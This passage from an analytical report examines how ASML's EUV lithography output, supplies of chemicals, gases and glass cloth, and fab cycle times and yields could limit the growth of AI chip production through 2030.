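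**passes per machine per year = wafers per hour × hours in a year × share of time running**

At 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, a machine makes about 591,000 passes a year. At that rate, a gigawatt of chips takes 3.4 machines working for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, bringing the total to around 700. Those machines could support about 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they were used only for AI chips. Sam Altman's goal of a gigawatt a week would use about a quarter of that capacity.

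The total of 700 includes machines that ASML would deliver during 2030, most of which would contribute little that year. Without them, the ceiling for 2030 falls to about 175 gigawatts.

If newer chips provided twice as many H100-equivalents per gigawatt as the 750,000 of 2025, 200 gigawatts would power 300 million, more than 20 times what the industry sold in 2025. Annual sales would pass 300 million in 2029 if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year. More efficient chips would make that date later, but the calculation supports Patel's view that ASML will become the main bottleneck around 2028 or 2029.

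Money is unlikely to limit how fast production grows. The three and a half machines needed for each gigawatt of compute cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs about $50 billion. AI companies could afford to pay several times the current price for the machines if that led to more being made.

### Whether 75 wafers an hour is realistic

ASML's throughput figures are about three times Patel's. In its April results interview, ASML (2026) said it had raised the rated speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. At that speed, 700 machines could support far more than 200 gigawatts.

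| Wafers per hour | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3.4 | about 210 |
| 115 | 2.2 | about 320 |
| 150 | 1.7 | about 410 |
| 230 | 1.1 | about 630 |

Patel doesn't explain why he uses 75 wafers an hour, but the amount of light probably accounts for part of the difference. ASML rates its machines at a standard exposure dose, and chipmakers often use more light to print the finest patterns cleanly. Doubling the dose would at most halve the speed, to 115 wafers an hour, so there must be other reasons too. Many machines are older and slower, and all of them spend time on test wafers, reprinting and waiting for other steps in the fab.

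Actual chip production suggests that 75 is about right for today's machines. Even at 20 passes each, which is high for 5 nm, the 3.8 million wafers made at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025 needed only 76 million passes. If memory, other processes and research needed as many again, which is a guess, the total was about 150 million. That is roughly 600,000 passes for each of 250 machines, close to Patel's 591,000.

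If those machines had all averaged their rated speed of 230 wafers an hour, they could have made about 450 million passes. That would mean two-thirds of their capacity went unused while chipmakers queued for more machines, so the rated speed is a poor guide to how much a fab gets out of a machine in a year. But Patel deliberately left out future improvements in speed, so the figure of 75 is probably too low for 2030.

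### Shipments up to 2026

ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but Patel says mass production with it began around 2020. Sales have grown unevenly since then. The table shows how many machines ASML recorded revenue for in its annual accounts, and its plan for 2026.

| Year | EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 18 |
| 2019 | 26 |
| 2020 | 31 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2022 | 40 |
| 2023 | 53 |
| 2024 | 44 |
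| 2025 | 48 |
| 2026 | about 65, plus 4 or 5 High-NA machines |

Growth from 2018 to 2025 averaged 15% a year. The dip in 2022 is partly an accounting effect, because ASML shipped some machines before it had finished testing them and recorded the revenue later.

Counts for 2025 range from 44 to 48, most likely because the count of 48 includes High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer patterns. NA stands for numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The standard machines are now called low-NA.

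RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) reported that 60 low-NA machines would be 25% more than in 2025, which implies 48. But ASML later said that shipping 65 would raise its EUV sales by more than 45%, according to the earnings call in Statement Dog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Sixty-five is 48% more than 44 and only 35% more than 48. Higher prices could explain some of that difference. However, ASML (2025) recorded the sale of a High-NA machine in the third quarter of 2025 alone, so 44 low-NA machines and four High-NA ones would be a plausible total. (ASML also sold 44 EUV machines of both types in 2024, which may have added to the confusion.)

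If that explanation is right, low-NA output will grow by nearly half in 2026, faster than ASML plans for either of the next two years.

### How ASML's plans changed in 2026

In April, ASML expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July it had raised the 2026 figure to about 65. ASML (2026) planned to increase output by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028. With both increases, it would make about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Starting from April's figure of 60, the same increases would give 101 machines in 2028.

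Patel had expected ASML to make only slightly more than 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with a very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering reaching that level in 2028. In *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*, Sterling and Vifflin (2026) described both increases as commitments, but ASML had committed only to the one for 2027. They also reported that the plans allowed for the needs of Terafab, Musk's project, which suggests that it was at least discussing EUV machines with ASML.

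Most of the extra output would come from faster assembly. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a few quarters earlier ASML took about 22 weeks to build and test a machine, and that it was aiming for 15 to 16. ASML planned to cut some tests, remove delays at suppliers and stop using production space for research.

The shorter build time explains why ASML could expand without new cleanrooms. If each machine takes 22 weeks to build, making 65 a year means having about 28 under construction at once. At 15 to 16 weeks, ASML could make 85 a year with about 25 under construction. Making 110 a year would mean having 32 to 34 under construction, and moving research machines and prototypes elsewhere could free some of the extra space.

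Running fewer tests also risks missing faults at the factory. Engineers would then have to find them during installation, when the machine is already taking up space in a customer's fab. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that quality would not fall and that customers were open to the change.

Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reported that by October ASML no longer expected to meet demand in 2027 or 2028 and was looking for ways to exceed the 30% increase planned for 2028. Some customers wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML started building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

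### Faster machines and High-NA

Counting machines understates the growth in capacity, because newer machines are faster. In Statement Dog's transcript, Dassen estimates that ASML will ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and that they will provide about 45% more wafer capacity. ASML is phasing out its older D model and will mostly build the faster E. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), production of the D will end when ASML runs out of a part that Zeiss makes for it.

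ASML expects its next model, due in volume around 2028, to print 260 wafers an hour. It has also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which it expects to raise throughput to 330 wafers an hour in 2031. Patel puts the current source's power at about 500 watts, so doubling it would raise current throughput by only 43%. A brighter source doesn't shorten the time the machine takes to load, align and move each wafer.

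Chipmakers can also upgrade machines they already own. ASML (2026) said in July that many upgrades were mainly software and needed little downtime, so customers got the extra output right away. Making the roughly 275 existing machines 10% faster would add as much capacity as about 27 new machines running at the original speed. ASML would need five months to build that many at its 2026 rate.

High-NA machines will take longer to have much effect. They can print in one exposure some patterns that need three on a low-NA machine, and chipmakers have reported cutting the steps for such a pattern from about 100 to 10. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had begun using a High-NA machine for some layers of its Panther Lake processors. Only four or five High-NA machines are due to ship in 2026. Even if they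 were as fast as low-NA machines and printed only patterns that otherwise need three exposures, they could replace at most about 15 low-NA machines.

Samsung and TSMC plan to adopt ASML's High-NA machines over the next several years, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). In September, they and Intel agreed to a technical change that could increase chip production on these machines by 40%. The change is probably a larger photomask. With today's masks, a High-NA machine prints only half the usual area in each scan, so it needs twice as many scans, and the largest AI processors don't fit in that area. A larger mask would solve both problems, but mask makers and fabs would need new equipment to make and handle it.

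### A revised ceiling for 2030

ASML's plans and the faster machines both raise Patel's limit. The estimates below start from 275 existing machines that average 75 wafers an hour. Some rows assume that machines shipped from 2026 onwards average 50% more wafers an hour. This is roughly consistent with ASML's ratings, which are about 160 wafers an hour for the D model and 230 to 260 for its replacements.

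| Shipments | Speed of new machines | Machines by the end of 2030 | Gigawatts of AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | Same as today's | about 700 | about 210 |
| 65, 85, then 110 a year | Same as today's | 755 | about 220 |
| 65, 85, then 110 a year | 50% faster | 755 | about 290 |
| 30% growth every year after 2026 | 50% faster | 864 | about 340 |

A range of 290 to 340 gigawatts is more realistic than 200, though it still assumes that all EUV machines are used for AI and that those delivered in 2030 run for the whole year. ASML's higher output adds little by itself and matters less than the speed of the machines, because most of the machines in use in 2030 would also exist under Patel's forecast.

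Rising use of EUV could lower these figures. ASML says newer memory processes need more EUV layers, so a gigawatt of chips would take more than two million passes. The chips would probably be better too, so fewer gigawatts wouldn't necessarily mean less compute.

### Caution about demand or a shortage of optics

The limit in March came partly from ASML's choice to prepare for lower demand. It found a way to make 110 machines a year in its existing buildings once customers showed they wanted them. Dassen also said ASML and its suppliers had already invested in the parts that take longest to make and were now getting more out of those investments. In 2022 the company had announced plans to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, but orders then grew more slowly than it had hoped.

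ASML made a similar mistake with immersion machines, the most advanced DUV type. In 2025 it told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer than customers ended up wanting, and sales were weak in the first half of 2026. Output then recovered quickly, and ASML's sales of new lithography machines of all types rose from 67 in the first quarter to 113 in the third. But ASML expected to ship only about 130 immersion machines in 2026, the same as in 2025, so the recovery shows how fast suppliers can return to an earlier level but is little evidence of how fast they can exceed it.

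Patel also blamed caution. He argued that suppliers had lived through too many booms and busts to believe forecasts of AI demand, and that each one prepared for a little less than its customer asked for. ASML had also kept its prices low even though it had no competitors. But in July, Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that ASML planned to raise prices despite resistance from TSMC. Higher prices could help suppliers pay for expansion.

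The October warning is better evidence of a physical limit. ASML had sold nearly all its machines for 2027 and customers wanted more, but it announced no further increase in output for that year and concentrated on 2028 and beyond. Even a company with plenty of money and orders seems to need more than a year to raise output beyond its existing plan.

Caution therefore probably explains most of the gap between 65 and 110 machines a year. To make more than 110, ASML will need new buildings, and Zeiss will need more people and equipment to make mirrors. It is unclear which of these would limit production first. Even 110 is well short of the 200 a year that the Samsung engineer would accept as evidence that the obstacles are mostly organisational.

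### What AGI could speed up

The quickest gains would probably come from machines already in fabs. The gap between 75 and 230 wafers an hour leaves room for perhaps a doubling if better scheduling and fewer reprints can recover some of the lost time. AI could do much of that through software within months. The part of the gap that comes from higher doses would remain until chemists developed photoresists that need less light. Other tools in the fab would also have to keep up, because faster lithography doesn't increase chip output if wafers then wait for etching.

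If ASML had no queue, had every part in stock and started assembly on the day AGI arrived, building and installing a lithography machine would take about seven months at the planned pace. The wafers it printed would take another six to eleven months to become working chips in a data centre. Only machines started within roughly six to eleven months of AGI could therefore contribute to compute growth in the first two years.

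Sustained growth depends on how many machines ASML ships compared with how many already exist. Under ASML's present plans, the total number of machines would grow from about 340 at the end of 2026 to 425 a year later and 535 by the end of 2028, or around 25% a year. Faster machines would raise capacity growth to about a third a year. If compute per wafer also rose by 25% a year and AI's share of wafers stayed fixed, new AI compute could grow by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is faster than the factor of 1.4 implied by SEMI's forecast for fabs, but well below the recent factor of 2.5.

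An industry that doubled every year would eventually have to double its number of lithography machines each year. Doing so in 2027 would mean shipping about 340 machines, four times as many as ASML plans, and Zeiss would have to make around 6,000 mirrors. AI could help train more technicians and might find ways to polish and test each mirror faster, but Zeiss would still need far more of its specialised equipment before it could make that many.

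## Chemicals, gases and wafers

Fabs use up blank wafers, chemicals and gases as they run, so a shortage can stop existing fabs as well as delay new ones, even if they have enough lithography machines. Most of these inputs come from only a few companies or countries. The last two rows of the table cover materials for package substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the circuit board below it.

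| Input | What it does | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Records each layer's pattern | Five companies in Japan |
| Acids and solvents | Clean and etch wafers | About a dozen, mostly in East Asia and Germany |
| Neon | Makes up most of the gas in DUV lasers | China, Ukraine, Russia and South Korea |
| Helium | Cools wafers and machines | US (43% of output), Qatar (33%), Russia (9%) |
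| Fluorine gases | Etch silicon and clean the inside of tools | A handful in South Korea, Japan and China |
| Silicon wafers | Form the base of every chip | Five: two in Japan, one each in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea |
| High-purity quartz | Lines the crucibles in which wafer makers melt silicon | Two in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, and one in China |
| Insulating film | Separates the wiring layers in a substrate | Ajinomoto, in Japan |
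| Glass cloth | Keeps the substrate flat as it heats up | Nittobo in Japan and Taiwan Glass |

Ajinomoto has over 95% of the market for its film, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). Chen, Thomas and Johnson estimate in *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* that the three quartz companies accounted for about 85% of shipments in 2023.

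High prices are unlikely to stop AI companies from getting these materials. The McKinsey Global Institute estimates that materials make up 25% of the cost of a 28 nm wafer, or about $750 in Taiwan. Leading-edge wafers cost more to make but sell for many times $750, so their buyers could pay several times today's price for any one material.

### Why supply grows slowly

Fabs limit some impurities to parts per trillion. One part per trillion is about a drop of water in 20 Olympic swimming pools. The basic chemical is often cheap and plentiful, but purifying it takes a special plant, with tanks, pipes and containers that don't contaminate it again.

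Fabs also test each new source before they rely on it. Engineers analyse samples and try them on partly processed wafers. They then process a batch with the new material on some wafers and the old material on the rest, and compare yields. At the leading edge, this comparison takes a full production cycle of three to five months. The chips then go through reliability tests, typically running hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The supplier also has to show that its batches are consistent.

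Fabs have good reason to be careful with chemicals. In early 2019, a bad batch of photoresist ruined so many wafers at TSMC that the company estimated it lost about $550 million in revenue that quarter.

Suppliers' schedules suggest roughly how long expansion takes. Water Online (2024) reported Mitsubishi Chemical's plan to make more of the resins that purify a fab's water. Mitsubishi Chemical Group's *九州事業所における半導体向け合成石英粉の生産能力増強について* (2024) announced an increase in production capacity for the synthetic quartz powder used in crucibles. Harima Chemicals Group's *Start of Construction of New Resist Resin Plant and New Research Building* (2026) gives dates for a plant that will make a photoresist ingredient. The table's entries for the two polishing projects come from Fukuoka Now and from Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment* (2026).

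| Product | Start | Planned production | Months | Added capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water purification resins | October 2024 (announced) | April 2026 | 18 | Not given |
| Photoresist resins | June 2026 (construction) | June 2028 | 24 | About 100% |
| Polishing pads | April 2027 (construction) | April 2029 | 24 | Not given |
| Polishing silica | March 2026 (announced) | February 2029 | 35 | About 20% |
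| Synthetic quartz powder | December 2024 (announced) | September 2028 | 45 | 35% |

Two of the schedules list construction separately from later steps. Harima expects to spend a year building its plant, start pilot production in July 2027 and begin mass production 11 months later. Fujibo, the polishing-pad maker, expects to finish its building about seven months before the plant starts operating. Neither company explains the gap, but equipment installation and customer testing probably account for much of it.

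Harima's plant has a floor area of only 750 square metres, yet it will roughly double the company's capacity for these resins. Fabs use little photoresist compared with water or gas, so plant size is unlikely to limit the supply of photoresist.

### How the industry got through past shortages

In July 2019, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic used in displays. Shipments of hydrogen fluoride fell sharply, but Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running by using stocks and other sources. By January 2020 the South Korean company Soulbrain could make hydrofluoric acid pure enough to replace much of what Japan had supplied. It did this so quickly partly because it already made the acid for chipmakers. Photoresist was harder to replace, but Japan soon approved some shipments, and it lifted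 the controls in 2023.

Neon supply suffered a larger shock in 2022. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, made 45–54% of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion stopped them, according to TechCentral's *Neon gas crisis threatens world's chip supplies* (2022). SPIE's *Supplying noble gases for photonics in war time* reported that prices in China rose tenfold in March, and Intel expected supply to stay tight well into 2023.

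Chipmakers had some warning, because neon prices had reportedly risen by over 600% after Russia occupied Crimea in 2014 (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022, *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*). According to JRC's *Rare Gases (Krypton, Neon, Xenon)* (2022), a European Commission briefing, stocks would help for a short time until companies added capacity elsewhere. Richard Barnett of the data firm Supplyframe estimated that new producers would need nine months to two years to start up. A South Korean steelmaker had already opened a neon plant that January, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry. By October, SK Hynix was buying about 40% of its neon within South Korea.

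US data show no sign of a collapse in neon use. *Helium and Rare Gases* (Goodin, 2026), a US Geological Survey summary, estimates that it rose from 180 million litres in 2021 to 190 million in 2022 and 210 million in 2023, with imports supplying the increase.

Quartz supply recovered fastest. The mines in Spruce Pine supply roughly 70–90% of the quartz for crucibles, the American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* estimates. Both producers there shut down on 26 September 2024 as Hurricane Helene approached, and five days later the Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024) reported that neither had a date for reopening. But Sibelco, the larger producer, suffered only minor damage and announced on 10 October that it had restarted production and shipments. Chen and colleagues found that customers' and producers' stocks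 were large enough to cover the interruption. A flood that destroyed the processing plants would have strained supply much more.

Helium has been scarce for most of 2026. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States and Israel, and its strikes damaged Qatari infrastructure (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). Russia restricted exports in April, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). Taiwan was badly exposed because it bought nearly 88% of its imported helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

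By mid-July the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). SK Hynix said it had enough helium in stock and several suppliers. In November, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company closing a plant, although one of the three companies supplying Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, was rationing deliveries. Chipmakers made up the shortfall with stocks and new trade routes, but these did not replace the lost production, so other users probably went short.

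Glass cloth ran short because demand from AI grew faster than producers had planned for, even though no disaster had struck. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026 (TrendForce, *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B*, 2026). Nittobo planned to triple its capacity for T-glass, the type that expands least when heated, within three years, but its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said "even this expansion will not be enough". In November the company raised its capacity target to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, 2026). Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expected the shortage to last through 2027.

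Demand for AI chips is straining the supply of Ajinomoto's insulating film too, and politics has made that supply less certain. James reported in August that, after China restricted exports of rare earths, Ajinomoto told Chinese customers it would cut deliveries by 30%. Chinese companies make less than 5% of the film China needs, and their substitutes are still being tested.

Chipmakers withstood the sudden shocks largely because they had stocks to draw on and each shock removed only part of the supply. A lasting rise in chip output would use up those stocks and then require new capacity, so the glass cloth shortage is a better guide to what might happen after AGI.

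### Which inputs would limit a tenfold increase

Leading-edge processors use only a small part of the world's silicon. Wafer makers ship 12 to 13 billion square inches a year, equivalent to about 115 million 300 mm wafers, and fabs used 3.8 million wafers at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025. Making ten times as many of these processors would take 34 million more wafers. If all the extra processors were for AI, Dylan Patel's estimates for Nvidia's Rubin chips imply that they would also need about 95 million memory wafers, so total wafer production would have to roughly double.

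The table compares that case with a tenfold rise in chips of every kind. Its figures are based on today's average gas and quartz use per wafer, which is probably too low for leading-edge wafers because they go through more steps.

| Input | Chipmakers' use now | World output | Use if wafer output doubled | Use if wafer output rose tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon (litres) | 600 million | 800 million | 1.2 billion | 6 billion |
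| Helium (cubic metres) | 32 million | 190 million | 64 million | 320 million |
| High-purity quartz (tonnes) | 6,000 | about 100,000 in the US alone | 12,000 | 60,000 |

The neon figure is converted from TechCentral's estimate of 540 tonnes a year. For helium, Goodin attributes 17% of American use to chips, optical fibre and controlled atmospheres, and the calculation applies that share to the whole world. The quartz figure is the roughest, and assumes that a 50-kilogram crucible lasts for about 1,000 wafers.

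**Neon** is plentiful in air, but the equipment to recover it is scarce. It makes up about 18 parts per million of air, and companies collect it at large plants that separate air into oxygen, nitrogen and other gases. American plants sold 1.1 billion cubic metres of argon in 2025. Producing that much required at least 118 billion cubic metres of air, which would have contained about 2.1 billion litres of neon. The plants sold 110 million litres of neon, or around 5% of that. Fitting more existing plants with neon recovery equipment could supply enough for a doubling of chip production. R&D World explains that large plants cost much less per unit of capacity, which is why the neon industry grew up around Ukraine's steelworks.

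**Helium** supply is harder to expand, because companies mostly extract the gas as a by-product of natural gas. The USGS (2025) expected world capacity to stay about the same until 2029. Known resources of roughly 40 billion cubic metres would last for decades even if chip production rose tenfold, so any shortage would come from having too few wells and processing plants. Chipmakers could outbid other users for the existing supply. Balloons and airships use 17% of American helium, and if the share is similar worldwide, diverting all of it to fabs would be enough to double chip production. A tenfold rise would need more helium than the world now produces, unless fabs captured and reused most of theirs. American users seldom recycle helium in large applications, though closed-loop systems are becoming more common.

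For **quartz**, the raw material is scarcer than the capacity to process it. Chen and colleagues doubt that companies will soon find many deposits as pure as those at Spruce Pine. Goodin (2026) reports in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* that China announced over 35 million tonnes of reserves in 2025, but that early tests reached only 99.995% to 99.998% purity, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. Still, the solar industry used 65,000 tonnes in 2023, slightly more than chipmakers would need for a tenfold rise. Chipmakers could outbid solar companies for the best quartz or pay for synthetic quartz, which is too expensive for most other uses.

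Silicon is abundant, but wafer makers would need many more furnaces to grow crystals and more machines to slice and polish them. Even doubling output would be a large construction programme for five companies.

The supply of materials used only in advanced chips would have to grow much faster than total wafer output. Making ten times as many leading-edge processors takes about ten times as much EUV photoresist and, if the extra chips are for AI, perhaps more than ten times as much glass cloth and insulating film. Nittobo's plan implies growth of roughly 40–50% a year, depending on how its fiscal years are counted. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take five to seven years.

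Glass cloth is therefore the most likely of these inputs to limit AI chips, followed by insulating film. Neither needs a rare raw material, since the cloth is made from common minerals and the film mostly from epoxy resin and silica. The shortage is of furnaces, looms, coating lines and the knowledge to run them. If each square metre of cloth supported 25% more compute every year, Nittobo's expansion would allow new AI compute to grow by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 a year, slightly faster than the 1.6 to 1.7 that ASML's plans would allow. The limit may also be moving further along the supply chain. In September, *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026) placed it in the machines that make the substrates.

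### What automated chemistry could speed up

AI systems with robotic laboratories could try thousands of photoresist recipes or glass compositions at once. They could also trace contamination to its source and design better purification plants. Some suppliers have already brought part of the testing in-house. Sumitomo Chemical has installed the exposure tools that chipmakers use at its photoresist site in Osaka, according to Indian Chemical News' *Sumitomo Chemical to build integrated Osaka facility for next gen chips*, so it can reject poor photoresists before a customer uses wafers to test them.

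Automation would do less to shorten the final tests, because engineers can't measure a new material's effect on yield until the wafers are finished. One production cycle and 1,000 hours of reliability testing together take about five to seven months. Fabs could test many materials in parallel, but if a batch failed, the supplier would have to correct the problem and start again. Better simulations might let fabs skip some tests, particularly when a supplier copies an existing plant exactly, but each skipped test would add risk.

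If robots cut the construction of a plant like Harima's from a year to four months, and testing took five to seven months, the new supply would arrive in nine to 11 months instead of 24. A highly automated industry might build a fab in about nine months, so the chemicals would be ready at around the same time as the fab if the suppliers started work when the fab's owner did. The suppliers would have to invest before receiving any orders from the fab, or its owner would have to pay for their plants in advance.

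## Processing time and yield in a new fab

A fab with all its tools and chemicals can start processing wafers, but the first ones take months to finish. Many chips will also be faulty until engineers have tuned the process.

### How long a wafer spends in the fab

Fab managers measure speed in days per mask layer. This is the average time a wafer takes to get through one round of lithography and the deposition, etching and cleaning that go with it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* gives a rate of 1 to 1.5 days for an average fab and 0.8 for the best, citing Robert Leachman, a professor of industrial engineering at Berkeley. By Patel's count, a 3 nm wafer has about 70 layers:

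**70 layers × 1 to 1.5 days per layer = 70 to 105 days, or 2.3 to 3.5 months**

The best fabs would need 56 days. These rates date from the 10 nm and 7 nm processes, and newer wafers seem to take somewhat longer. In 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* put the cycle time at about three months for TSMC's 5 nm process and well above that for 3 nm. TSMC planned to start volume production at 3 nm in the second half of 2022, but told investors to expect no revenue from it until early 2023 because the wafers would take so long. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as the typical cycle time for 2 nm.

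Wafers spend most of this time waiting. They travel in lots of 25, which often have to queue for tools. An engineer posting on the SemiWiki forum as jms_embedded estimated from published figures that the full cycle takes three to five times as long as the processing itself. On that estimate, a 3 nm wafer spends 14 to 35 days being processed. The middle of the range is about 22 days of processing and 66 days of waiting in an 88-day cycle.

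Even the 22 days include some waiting. A lithography machine may need only a minute for each wafer, but Leachman points out that 45 minutes can pass before a robot takes the lot away, because no wafer leaves until all 25 are done. Smaller lots would shorten this wait. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that plans to make 2 nm chips, is building its whole fab around tools that handle one wafer at a time. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a presentation by a Rapidus executive, cites a simulation from 2000 in which single-wafer tools shortened the cycle and lots of 13 wafers shortened it further.

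### What faster wafers would cost

Little's law, a basic result about queues, connects a fab's speed with the number of wafers inside it:

**wafers in progress = wafers finished per day × cycle time in days**

A fab that finishes 1,000 wafers a day and takes 88 days over each one has 88,000 wafers in progress. It could shorten the cycle by starting fewer wafers, but then its tools would sometimes stand idle. Robinson (2018), in *FabTime Cycle Time Management Newsletter*, gives a standard approximation for how waiting grows as a tool gets busier:

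**total time ÷ processing time = 1 + variability × (busy time ÷ idle time)**

Variability covers breakdowns, uneven arrivals and anything else that makes the flow irregular. The table applies the formula to a fab with 22 days of processing, with variability set so that the cycle takes 88 days when tools are busy 85% of the time.

| Share of time tools are busy | Cycle time (days) | Wafers finished per day | Wafers in progress |
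|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 590 | 20,000 |
| 70% | 49 | 820 | 41,000 |
| 85% | 88 | 1,000 | 88,000 |
| 95% | 243 | 1,120 | 272,000 |

Cutting the cycle time from 88 days to 49 would reduce this fab's output by 18%. When chips are scarce, that loss outweighs the benefit of a shorter cycle, so fabs with full order books, such as TSMC's 3 nm fabs, probably accept the longer queues.

The formula describes a single tool, so applying it to a whole fab overstates how much output the fab would lose by shortening its queues. A fab could keep its EUV machines busy and buy spare units of cheaper tools, which would shorten most of the queues without reducing output. If AI halved variability through better scheduling and maintenance, the cycle would fall to 55 days at full output. As the wafers in progress fell from 88,000 to 55,000, the fab would finish an extra 33,000, or about a month's production.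 It would get that gain only once, because a shorter cycle doesn't raise the number of wafers the tools can process each day.

### How fast priority lots move

Fabs already rush some lots through, which gives a rough idea of the physical minimum processing time. Most of these "hot lots" go to the front of each queue. For the most urgent ones, the fab keeps tools idle so that the lot never waits.

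TSMC did this on a larger scale during the car-chip shortage of 2021. SemiMedia's *TSMC shortens lead time for automotive chips* (2021) reported that "super hot runs" would cut the cycle from 40–50 days to 20–25, but would also make tools less efficient, disrupt the schedule and might lower yield. Most car chips use mature nodes. If the chips had 40 to 50 layers, as 28 nm chips do, the rushed wafers took about half a day per layer. At that rate, a 3 nm wafer would take 35 days.

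Rapidus promises to process ordinary 2 nm lots in 50 days and urgent ones in 15. Fifteen days would allow only about five hours per layer for a 70-layer wafer, which is roughly the lowest estimate of pure processing time. Converge Digest reported that Rapidus had measured working 2 nm transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the fab, but a finished chip also needs many layers of wiring above the transistors.

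Fabs can't give every lot priority. By Robinson's formula, if tools are busy 85% of the time and 10% of lots are "hot" (prioritized), the rest wait about 9% longer. If 25% are hot, the rest wait 27% longer and the hot lots start to delay each other. Robinson therefore recommends keeping hot lots to 5–10% of the wafers in progress. Better traffic control might raise that limit a little. *Proactive Hot Lot Routing for OHT Systems in Semiconductor Fab* uses reinforcement learning to steer ordinary transport vehicles out of a hot lot's way, because giving hot lots too much priority can reduce a fab's output. Some customers pay TSMC double for expedited production, according to a JPMorgan analysis cited in Wccftech's *TSMC’s Chip Demand Is So Gigantic That Customers Are Willing to Pay*.

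Test wafers are good candidates for hot lots, and Robinson lists research lots among those that fabs often expedite. Engineers tuning a new fab might therefore get a result in five to seven weeks, even if ordinary production takes more than three months.

### Why large chips suffer most from defects

A stray particle or a badly formed wire can ruin a chip. If such defects land at random, the simplest model of yield is:

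**Y = exp(−A × D)**

Y is the share of chips that work, A is the chip's area, and D is the defect density, the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A × D is the average number of fatal defects per chip, and the exponential is the probability that a chip has none.

For an 8 cm² chip, about the size of the H100's processor, a density of 0.1 defects per cm² gives an average of 0.8 defects per chip and a yield of 45%. Doubling the density to 0.2 cuts the yield to 20%, so a wafer with room for 65 of these chips would produce 13 working ones instead of 29. The same doubling would lower the yield of a 1 cm² phone processor only from 90% to 82%.

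Real AI chips have higher yields than the formula predicts, because designers include spare cores and switch off the faulty ones. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more chips without any. Splitting a processor into chiplets raises the yield too.

Yield percentages therefore mean little without the chip's size. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, made this complaint in December 2024 after reports that TSMC's trial production at 2 nm had yields above 60%, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%*. Defect density is a better measure, but TSMC has published values only occasionally. *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reported 0.09 defects per cm² for TSMC's 7 nm process three quarters after volume production began, and 0.10 to 0.11 for 5 nm in August 2020. At those densities, 41% to 49% of 8 cm² chips would have no defects.

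### How engineers bring the defects down

Inspection tools between steps catch some problems, such as particles shed by a worn part, within hours. Other faults show up only when engineers test the finished circuits, so a mistake in an early layer can stay hidden for the rest of the cycle. Testing a fix can then take another full pass through the fab, plus a week or two if the fix needs a new photomask.

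Suppose a new process starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, and each full pass through the fab lets engineers remove a third of the remaining defects.

| Passes completed | Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 45% |

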